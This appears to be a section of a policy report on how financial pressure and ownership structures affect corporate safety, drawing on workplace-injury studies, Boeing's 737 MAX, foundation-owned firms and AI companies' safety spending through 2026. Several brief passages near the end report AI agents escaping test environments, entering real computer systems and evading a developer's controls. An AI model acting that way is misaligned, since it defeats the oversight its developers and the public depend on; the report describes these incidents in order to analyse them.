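| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers' other businesses gained cash when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 oil companies |

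Each of the three tests has a serious weakness, but the weaknesses differ, so the tests are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. An earlier, smaller study found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that it counted violations instead of injuries, and that a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule.

Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury also costs the company roughly $99,000, though they advise taking the figure "with a grain of salt". A company short of cash may therefore cut safety work that would have paid for itself later, because it needs the savings now.

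Extra money can improve or worsen safety, depending on where it comes from. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when metal prices rose, American mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. An hour spent on precautions gives up more revenue when the metal is worth more. But injuries fell when a price change gave a mine extra cash without making its own metal more valuable.

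AI companies resemble the first kind of mine when demand is growing quickly. Their revenue helps them pay for safety research, but it also makes each week of delay more expensive. A rich company may therefore fund a large safety team and still refuse to wait for its results.

Lenders, like shareholders, can weaken safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more influence over them. The paper attributes this to creditors pushing the companies to cut costs.

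### Quarterly profit targets

Financial analysts forecast a listed company's profit each quarter, and investors can react sharply if the company falls even slightly short. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast for late 2004 by one cent a share. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined whether this pressure affected injuries at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011.

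Caskey and Ozel could not directly observe the pressure on companies to meet earnings forecasts, so they looked for companies that had met their forecast exactly or beaten it by no more than two cents a share. Such companies are more likely than others to have stretched to reach the forecast. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports 4.24 injuries per 100 workers at these companies, against 3.69 at the rest. In a 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel put the difference at about 12%.

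Among companies that only just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where employees produced more and where the company had cut optional spending. This is consistent with employees hurrying and managers cutting training or supervision. But company accounts do not list safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel had to infer cuts to it from a much broader category of costs. Their comparison group also included companies that tried hard to meet their forecasts and narrowly missed, which may have hidden some of the effect.

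The link between financial pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies that relied on government contracts. In each case, a union, insurer or government customer could make an injury expensive for the company fairly quickly. Managers under financial pressure seem to give safety more attention when neglecting it would soon cost the company money.

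Later researchers have used Caskey and Ozel's method to study other harms. UCLA Anderson Review describes one study that found nearly 14% more wage theft, such as unpaid overtime, at companies that only just met their forecasts. Another team found that injuries were 10% higher when short sellers, who profit from a falling share price, were targeting a company. These studies extend the original finding to new data, but none is a direct replication.

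Market attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where the company's own oversight was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers at these companies also talked more about safety on calls with investors. Analysts may therefore improve safety by asking about it, even if the targets they set may harm it. Analysts could ask an AI company about safety only if it published safety information they could compare from one quarter to the next.

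### Two kinds of buyout

If quarterly targets make workplaces more dangerous, workplaces should become safer when a company leaves the stock market. This can happen through a private equity buyout, in which an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and plans to sell it within several years. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies but did not change after buyouts of companies that were already private.

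The drop in injuries after buyouts doesn't fit the simplest reading of Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier work, which linked debt to more injuries, because buyouts usually add debt. Relief from quarterly targets may have outweighed the extra debt. UCLA Anderson Review suggests another reason: the new owners want a clean safety record to show the next buyer. That would make safety valuable to a profit-seeking owner without any change in the company's purpose.

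Outcomes were much worse in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms had bought in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. It used the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

In a simple comparison, deaths during the stay or the next 90 days rose by about 2% after a private equity buyout. But the nursing homes also began taking healthier patients, which could have hidden some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how much closer they lived to a private equity home than to another home. This distance affects which home a patient chooses, but should have little to do with how ill she is. With this method, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by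 11%. Gupta and colleagues (2024) reported the same figure in the version they published in a finance journal.

They estimate that this amounted to about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The homes hired more registered nurses. Deaths rose proportionally more among patients who had been less ill. Those patients may have depended more on assistants for help with things like getting to the toilet safely.

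The estimate varies from 2% to 11% depending on the method. The 11% figure applies most directly to patients who chose a home because it was close, though a further analysis found a similar average for other patients. Private equity firms also chose which homes to buy, so the results may not apply to homes they didn't buy. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that care had worsened, and two studies found that homes owned by private equity did as well as others or better during the COVID-19 pandemic.

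The difference between the two kinds of buyout is probably partly due to who pays for mistakes. A company loses time and money when a worker is injured. A nursing home gets about three-quarters of its revenue from the government, and its patients often cannot judge the care or move elsewhere, so poor care may cost it little. Both kinds of buyer wanted profit, but safety helped the first earn it and may have reduced it for the second.

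### What a stock market listing does to research

Safety research often takes years to produce results, so the effect of going public on other long-term research is relevant. This effect is hard to measure because companies choose when to go public. As Bernstein explained in *IPOs and Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), a company may go public just after a breakthrough, and its next ideas would probably be less impressive even if it had stayed private.

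Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with companies that applied to do so and then withdrew. Some withdrew because their research was going badly, which would bias a direct comparison, so he used movements in the Nasdaq index while each company was trying to sell its shares. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research, so one of two similar companies could go public while the other withdrew because it had applied when the market was falling.

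Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reports that the average quality of companies' patents, measured partly by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after the companies went public. Companies that stayed private continued much as before. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that had gone public. The patents of inventors who stayed fell in quality by 48%, so departures alone do not explain the decline.

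The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Bernstein (2011) estimated a 50% fall in novelty in an earlier draft. Nearly a third of the withdrawn listings between 1985 and 2003 came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, and companies from that year may not be typical.

Listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies' technology, which improved their access to outside ideas while their internal research got worse. *Going Public* (2015) similarly predicted that listed companies would innovate more but take fewer risks and make fewer breakthroughs.

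For an AI company such as Anthropic, the inventors' departures may be the more useful warning, though people who joined to work on safety may be less likely than the average inventor to leave after gaining a sudden fortune. Buying start-ups may not make up for departures, because a company can buy a promising product more easily than a habit of careful testing. Bernstein did not separately examine companies with protections like Anthropic's, so his results don't show whether such protections would have kept the inventors.

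### Boeing's 737 MAX

Accident experts, Congress and prosecutors all investigated Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, so the record is unusually detailed. It can help show how financial pressure affects a particular decision, which statistics on thousands of workplaces cannot.

Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. The following July, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing soon decided to put larger engines on its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft.

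The new engines changed how the plane handled in certain steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In October 2018, a false reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

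In their final report, published in September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great financial pressure, and that managers had tried hard to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

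Boeing also had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The company's safety analysis continued to assume that pilots would react much faster.

In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the American aviation regulator about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors accused its employees of choosing profit over candour, but also said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not helped with it.

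Indonesian investigators listed nine factors behind the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor and the wrong assumptions about pilots, but also a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the airline's failure to deal with a fault on the previous flight. They did not list financial pressure. Accident investigators mainly ask what failed, so the omission does not clear Boeing's managers, but the case that financial pressure contributed to the crashes rests on other evidence.

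The committee's documents show that Boeing was under pressure and that some decisions about training and design saved it money. Whether Boeing would have noticed the danger under less pressure is a matter of interpretation, because engineers also make mistakes when they have plenty of time.

It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from shareholders. Critics blame a culture devoted to the share price, and Boeing spent more than $40 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and early 2019. It could certainly have afforded to make MCAS use both sensors. But a company with no shareholders would still have worried about losing customers to Airbus. Boeing is therefore a better example of a rich company under competitive pressure than of one that could not pay for safety.

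Boeing's directors seem to have known very little about the safety of its aircraft. Shareholders sued them, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed after finding that the complaint plausibly described a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular discussion of it. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting fault, and their insurers paid. They already had the power to demand safety reports, so a board chosen to protect the company's mission might have done no better if it had received the same reports.

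### Applying the evidence to AI companies

Most of these studies measure harm to a company's own workers or customers, but the worst harm from AI could fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Pollution is a closer comparison. UCLA Anderson Review reports that American companies released 15% more toxins when under pressure to meet a profit forecast. In China, state-owned companies under similar pressure also emitted more toxic gas, even though private investors did not control them. These findings suggest that pressure can lead companies to neglect outsiders too, and that changing who owns a company may not be enough to prevent it.

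The factors that weakened the effect in Caskey and Ozel's study are mostly missing in AI. No insurer raises a developer's premiums when its models become slightly more dangerous, and no union bargains on the public's behalf. Government customers could refuse to buy from careless developers, as they sometimes do with companies that injure their workers, but they would need a way to tell which developers are careless.

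An effect of the usual size would also be very hard to detect in AI companies. Suppose financial pressure makes serious AI accidents 12% more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting that with a standard statistical test, researchers would need roughly 1,200 accidents in each of two equal groups of companies, one under pressure and one not. Rose had about 1,000 accidents in total, from thirty years of flying, and her result was still uncertain.

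The percentages don't carry over to AI companies either. A 12% increase in sprains and broken bones is a modest change in a familiar risk, and it happened under laws that punish unsafe employers. An AI company under weaker regulation might respond much more strongly to the same pressure. It might also respond less, since its founders and many of its staff may care more about safety than the managers of an ordinary factory do.

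The problem is worse when the harm from a cut takes longer to appear. A factory manager who cuts maintenance may see more injuries within a year or two. An AI developer that skips a test might suffer no consequences until it has released several more models, and by then the person who made the decision may have been promoted or left.

Researchers could count near misses, such as an AI agent escaping from a test environment, instead of disasters. Airlines have long done this, and Rose had far more incidents than accidents to study. But the largest airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher, and she warned that careful airlines might simply report more of what went wrong. An AI company that spent heavily on monitoring its models could likewise appear more dangerous than a rival that did little monitoring.

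## How long mission-protecting ownership has lasted elsewhere

A Danish foundation that spends its dividends on scientific research has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the nineteenth century. It is an industrial foundation, meaning one that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary business. Such foundations have the longest record of protecting companies from investors who might want to change them. But a company can outlast its rivals without its mission ever costing it much money, so the record is useful for AI companies only in cases where the mission did cost a lot.

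### Industrial foundations

A founder who creates a Danish industrial foundation gives it shares and can never take them back. The foundation's board usually chooses its own successors. A government agency must approve changes to the foundation's charter and can replace the board, though it rarely does. Thomsen (2018) reports in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* that foundation-owned companies account for about 5% of Danish employment, half of the country's research and development, and 70% of its stock market value.

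Foundation-owned companies tend to last longer than other companies. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, against 10% of the rest. Companies that closed or disappeared in a merger counted as not surviving.

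The comparison makes foundation ownership look more durable than it is, because founders often hand a company to a foundation some 30 years after starting it. Companies that failed in their first decade never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Counting only companies that reached the age of 30 removes this problem, and a large gap remains. About 70% of the foundation-owned companies survived to 60, compared with 20% of the others.

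But founders choose which companies to give away. If they mostly give foundations healthy companies they never wanted to sell, those companies would outlive others even if the foundations did nothing. Thomsen and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the difference. They also found no clear evidence that foundation-owned companies were less likely than family-owned ones to close or merge in a given year. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a committed owner, whether a foundation or a family.

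Foundation-owned companies borrowed less and kept their managers longer, but they were more likely than family firms to replace managers after a loss.

The evidence that foundation ownership increases investment is weaker. Thomsen and colleagues scored companies on capital spending, how long their assets last, and whether they reported research costs. Large foundation-owned companies scored slightly lower than other large companies. Evidently, a patient owner can keep a company alive for decades without making it spend more on long-term investments, which include safety research.

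Foundation ownership does not seem to ruin profits. In the research Thomsen reviews, large foundation-owned companies earned a higher return on their assets than other large companies between 2000 and 2012, while small ones earned less than other small companies. Overall, foundation-owned companies' sales grew more slowly. A brewer can survive slow growth, but an AI developer that grows more slowly than its rivals may become unable to afford the chips it needs.

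In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) looked beyond Denmark, comparing foundation-controlled companies with similar companies that had other owners, 296 listed companies in all. The foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable and as highly valued as the others. They did especially well in industries such as life sciences, where outsiders struggle to judge quality. This fits Hansmann's theory of why buyers trust nonprofits.

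Schröder and Thomsen also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies invested more and earned more than listed ones. They suggest that outside shareholders may weaken a foundation's long-term commitment. That would be a warning for Anthropic, but an earlier study in Thomsen's review found that listed foundation-owned companies did better than their peers and unlisted ones did worse.

Environmental and social ratings come closer to measuring whether a company pursues an aim that costs it money. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) found that foundation-owned companies had higher ratings and kept up their efforts during the financial crisis. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the advantage at about 8 percentage points. An earlier draft by Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies had higher ratings than family firms, but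 only that they did no worse than investor-owned companies. Companies can also raise their ratings by publishing good policies, which costs much less than following them.

Industrial foundations paid for much of this research. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2019) discloses that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the survival study. The researchers published several results unflattering to their funders, which is reassuring, but a study by researchers without such funding would be more convincing.

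### Hershey's trustees try to sell

A charitable trust that supports a school for children in need owns part of the American chocolate maker Hershey. In 2002, the trust held 31% of the company's common shares and 77% of its votes, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. That July, the trustees told the company to look for a buyer. They argued that the school depended too heavily on one company and that the trust should diversify.

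Investors liked the plan, and Hershey's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2007). Many people in the town of Hershey disliked it because about 6,200 of them worked for the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it. A lawyer for the trust argued that Fisher had no authority to make this request, according to the Herald-Standard.

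The trustees gave up on the sale in September, despite a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, and the shares fell to $65. In the Lawrence Journal-World article *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*, a spokesman for the trustees' side said they had decided on financial grounds, though the court case was "in the back of people's minds". He also said a rival offer from Nestlé and Cadbury was too low.

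The trustees' mission was to support the school, and a sale might have served that mission well. The attorney general instead protected the town, whose residents could vote but had no representative among the trustees. A public official, like investors, can therefore defeat the guardians of a mission, and may have other priorities. OpenAI's arrangements also rely on attorneys general, and California's is also an elected politician.

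The trust kept its control. In 2016, Hershey's directors unanimously rejected a $23 billion bid from Mondelez, and Fortune (2016) reported that no sale could happen without the trust, which by then held 81% of the votes. Hershey shares still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments. Robert Sitkoff complained to Fortune (2016) that this exposed the children's money to "needless risk", so the trust's lasting control may have come at the expense of the children it was meant to support.

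### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk through special shares. In 2025, sales of the company's weight-loss drug Wegovy were disappointing, and it appointed a new chief executive to revive them. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the board had proposed adding a few members with new skills, but the foundation wanted much wider changes to the board, and they could not agree.

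The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) announced its candidates for the board on the day the dispute became public. Just over three weeks later, the chair, the vice-chair and five other directors left at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November. Shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). He already chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016.

The foundation avoided two mistakes that OpenAI's board made in 2023. It had an experienced leader ready to take over, and it left the new chief executive in place, so employees had less reason to revolt. It also had an easier case to make, because investors wanted better results too.

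BioSpace reports that Sørensen told investors that this was "not at all" how the foundation wanted to govern in the long run and that he expected to stay for two or three years. Even a foundation with undisputed power may prefer to use it rarely.

The Deccan Herald describes the dispute at Novo Nordisk as a disagreement over strategy. Nobody had asked the company to give up profit for a charitable aim. The episode is good evidence that a foundation can quickly replace a listed company's board, but not that it would do so to put such an aim ahead of profit.

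### Missions that need profit

Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure investors in OpenAI. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep the school funded, and they would breach that duty if they appointed directors who neglected profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put shareholders first.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four aims. One is to give the company a stable base, which Fried and Reiter think the foundation achieves simply by keeping control. The other three, which depend on dividends, are to support medical research, diabetes care in hospitals, and wider scientific and social causes. The foundation can therefore do more good when the company earns more, whereas OpenAI's foundation may have to stop a profitable product to fulfil its mission.

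This is mostly convincing, though it understates how far the interests of a foundation and other shareholders can diverge over a takeover. Hershey's other shareholders would have gained from a sale in 2002, and Novo Nordisk's shareholders cannot accept a generous bid that the foundation opposes. But a foundation that refuses to sell gives up a one-off gain, while a safety mission may require a new sacrifice with every model, and those sacrifices could grow as the company does.

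### Companies without outside investors

A company can avoid the conflict between mission guardians and investors by having no investors. Fried and Reiter name three such companies: the engineering group Bosch, the outdoor clothing maker Patagonia, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser.

Since the 1960s, Bosch has kept voting control separate from ownership of most of its shares. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no control, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. The founder's descendants have nearly all the remaining votes. This arrangement has not prevented misconduct or protected the company from competition. In 2019, German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million over its part in the diesel emissions scandal, and in 2025 it announced 13,000 job cuts to reduce costs.

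In 2022, Patagonia's founding family gave all the company's voting shares to a trust and the other shares to an environmental nonprofit, which receives the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest. Nobody outside can demand higher profits, but the family still helps guide all three organisations, so it is not yet clear whether the structure can work without them.

The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns all of Mozilla Corporation, which has promoted privacy and an open internet for two decades. The corporation has no outside shareholders to please, but it depends on a rival for most of its revenue. Google pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser and also makes the competing browser Chrome. Mozilla cut about a quarter of its staff in 2020. Anthropic's dependence on Google is different because Anthropic pays Google for computing power, but neither company's legal structure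 makes an essential business partner easier to replace.

The Guardian may be the best example of ownership that has preserved a costly aim. The Scott Trust, which dates from 1936, exists to keep the paper running and independent. The paper has often lost money, and the trust covers the losses from an endowment of more than £1 billion, much of which it raised by selling profitable businesses. Anthropic's trustees have no such fund, and even £1 billion would cover little more than a week of Anthropic's recent spending on computing.

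AI developers could hardly copy these companies. Bosch funded decades of growth largely from its own profits, and Firefox cost far less to build than a leading AI model. OpenAI began without investors and decided within four years that donations would not be enough.

### Etsy under pressure

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had outside investors and almost no protection from them. In 2012, the nonprofit B Lab certified it as a B Corp, which means it met B Lab's social and environmental standards. This certification is separate from PBC status. Etsy listed its shares in 2015 at $16 each, and two years later they were worth about a third less.

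In May 2017, a hedge fund that owned about 2% of Etsy's shares publicly demanded that the company cut costs and asked it to consider selling itself. On the same day, Etsy announced that its board had replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, one of its directors. Within two months, Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff.

B Lab required companies like Etsy to become PBCs to keep their certification. At the time, conversion required approval from holders of two-thirds of the shares. Silverman decided not to try, and Etsy's certification lapsed at the end of the year.

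Etsy's shares rose more than tenfold in the four years after the change, so investors clearly gained, but it is less clear how much the mission suffered. Etsy was losing money before the hedge fund appeared, so a board devoted to the mission might also have cut costs. Etsy gave up the commitment that would have limited its directors, but it later began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries, which costs little per parcel and may help sales by appealing to buyers of handmade goods.

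### Google's promises of 2004

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had far more protection. Before the company listed its shares in 2004, they wrote to future shareholders that Google was not a conventional company and would not become one. They kept shares with ten votes each so investors could not overrule them. They promised to put long-term results first, not to forecast quarterly profits, and not to take payment for including anyone in search results.

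Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept the promises that protected their own freedom. They still hold about half the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Alphabet still does not forecast its quarterly profits. It has also funded expensive projects for years before they earned any money, including self-driving cars and much of its AI research.

The promise about payment held up less well. In 2012, Google turned its product search into a service that listed only sellers who paid. Google labelled the listings as advertising and could argue that its main results remained free, but critics thought it had broken the promise. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

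In 2018, after employees protested a military contract, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

Page and Brin held half the votes through special shares, so shareholders could not have forced either change on them. But nobody was there to stop the two founders, or the managers they backed, from breaking the company's promises. Anthropic's founders have a similar advantage over public shareholders, but they would have to win over at least one of the trust's directors to break a promise the board wanted to keep.

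### DeepMind's search for independence

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to protect its mission after selling the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never published the members' names. The founders later spent years negotiating for more independence and suggested a legal form that British charities often use. They argued that no single company should control very powerful AI.

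The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks with DeepMind that year. DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts the same year. Its founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have needed another backer and had to give up the technology Google owned. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

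Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, obtained its independent board as a condition of its sale to Unilever. Founders have the most power to demand such protection before they accept a buyer's or investor's money.

After DeepMind failed to win more autonomy from Google, it kept its own leader, Demis Hassabis, and continued to publish safety research. The failure does not show that Google spends less on safety than it otherwise would have. But Google's managers decide how much safety research to fund, and no separate body can stop them from cutting it.

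### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

Other PBCs listed before Anthropic, though all were much smaller. Laureate Education, which runs universities, listed as one in 2017. In February 2021, Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC. Its shareholders approved the change almost unanimously.

Veeva's annual revenue nearly doubled in the next four years. But its stated benefits are making its customers' industries more productive and creating good jobs. A software company would want productive customers anyway, so the status seldom requires shareholders to give up anything.

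Other PBCs have struggled. AppHarvest, which grew vegetables in large greenhouses, went bankrupt in 2023, two and a half years after listing. The shoe maker Allbirds listed in 2021 and lost more than 90% of its value within three years. High costs and weak sales explain these failures better than PBC status does, since ordinary companies in the same position also failed. PBC status also did not protect the companies' missions from commercial failure.

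No large company appears to have given up PBC status after listing, though few have had a strong reason to, since the status requires so little of them. xAI dropped it while still a private company.

### Comparing the cases

Protection has lasted longest where the mission needed profit or where there were no outside investors to object to its cost. None of these companies kept a very costly mission for decades while relying on investors who wanted the highest return. Few companies have combined the two, so the lack of successes is weaker evidence than a long list of failures would be. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine them, and each has stronger control over its board than Etsy or DeepMind ever had.

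The table gives a rough judgement of how severely each mission conflicts with profit.

| Company | Outside investors | Conflict with profit | Who could end the protection | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk | Yes | Mild | The foundation, under Danish supervision | Foundation still in control |
| Hershey | Yes | Mild | The trustees, if the state and courts allowed it | Trust still in control |
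| Bosch | Almost none | Mild | The trust that holds the votes | In place since the 1960s |
| Patagonia | None | Moderate | The trust that holds the votes | In place since 2022 |
| Mozilla | None | Moderate | The foundation | In place, but dependent on Google's payments |
| Ben & Jerry's | Yes, through its owner | Severe | Nobody, under the original agreement | Owner forced out the independent directors after 25 years |
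| Etsy | Yes | Moderate | The board, which shareholders elected | Certification lapsed in 2017 |
| Google | Yes | Moderate | The founders | Founders kept control but not every promise |
| DeepMind | Yes, through its owner | Potentially severe | Google | Never gained independence |
| Veeva | Yes | Mild | The board and a majority of votes | PBC since 2021 |

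## What AI companies have spent and given up for safety

No leading AI developer appears to publish its annual spending on safety. Outsiders can look at indirect measures, all of them biased, and at the few cases, mostly from 2026, in which a company publicly delayed, restricted or refused something.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. Alphabet and Meta publish their total spending on research and development without separating out safety. OpenAI is private and does not have to publish accounts.

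The closest figure to a safety budget comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September 2026. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%. The safety work included alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and testing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

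These shares may be too low. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. But Anthropic itself decided what to count as safety. A single week also cannot show whether the share is rising or falling, though the company says it will publish the measurement regularly.

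Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If half of that went to research, a 6% share of the research spending would be roughly $270 million, excluding salaries, or 1.6% of the company's revenue in those six months.

Other companies could publish the same kind of figure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run and publish what share of its computing power goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share is 66% at a company going at full speed and 20% at one that has slowed down. They warn that companies could cheat a simple version of the scheme, for instance by relabelling work, but they think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The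 scheme is meant to verify a slowdown, so it would not show how much of the remaining computing power went to safety.

Figures on staff are less complete. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work in 2026 and then began moving more than 100 others. A hundred people are about 2% of its staff. Outsiders don't know how many employees worked on safety before, so they cannot say how large an increase this is. Some of the new work also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, which any company would want to do.

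Published research is easier to count than safety spending. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, 383 of 2,157 papers (18%) concerned safety or reliability, compared with 13% at six American universities. But a company can do good safety work without publishing it, and a paper may cost very little. The count also covers some companies better than others, since the researchers collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's. The researchers found that the companies mostly studied models before release and did little research on what happened once people were using them.

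Outside ratings mostly measure policies and openness. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. A study published that August scored companies on voluntary promises they had made to the White House. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, with scores from 50% to 83%, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. Both ratings relied heavily on what companies chose to publish, so a company could score well by writing good documents.

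METR had much closer access to Anthropic in 2026, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was also measuring how quickly Anthropic's AI was improving, not how much the company spends on safety.

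### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways for people to control AI far more intelligent than themselves. The goal was to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort.

The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI could keep it while the team's share of its computing power fell to almost nothing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and its total then tripled every year, reaching 2,700 units in the fourth year. If the team received 20 units each year, its share would fall from 20% to 0.7%. If OpenAI meant 20 units spread over the whole four years, the team would get 5 units a year and end up with 0.2%.

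The team apparently did not get even that. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing 20%. The sources also said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%, so it could have put off providing most of the computing power until the final year. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this account.

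Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term risks at OpenAI had left.

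OpenAI has since disbanded two smaller teams. The first, which it closed in October 2024, advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. The second, which it closed in February 2026, was devoted to explaining and protecting the company's mission. Neither closure proves that OpenAI cut its safety work, since safety researchers may have more influence on a product team than in a separate department, though outsiders can track separate teams more easily.

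A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI for as long as the pledge lasted, and Sutskever sat on it until the November 2023 crisis, yet managers decided who got computing power. A monthly report to the directors on how much computing power the team had requested and received would have given them a chance to enforce the pledge.

### Costly choices in 2026

Companies gave up more in public in 2026 than in any earlier year. The table lists the main examples.

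| Date | Choice | Stated reason | Likely cost | Who decided, where known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other sales linked to the government | Dario Amodei announced it |
| February to June | Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale | The model's skill at hacking | Part of a lead of several months | The founders, reportedly with the trust's agreement |
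| August | OpenAI paused some training | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Not disclosed |
| August | Anthropic suspended some security tests and riskier training | Its models had entered real computer systems | Slower development | Not disclosed |
| By mid-September | Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security | Not disclosed | Mark Zuckerberg announced it |
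| September | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | Agents had evaded its controls | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
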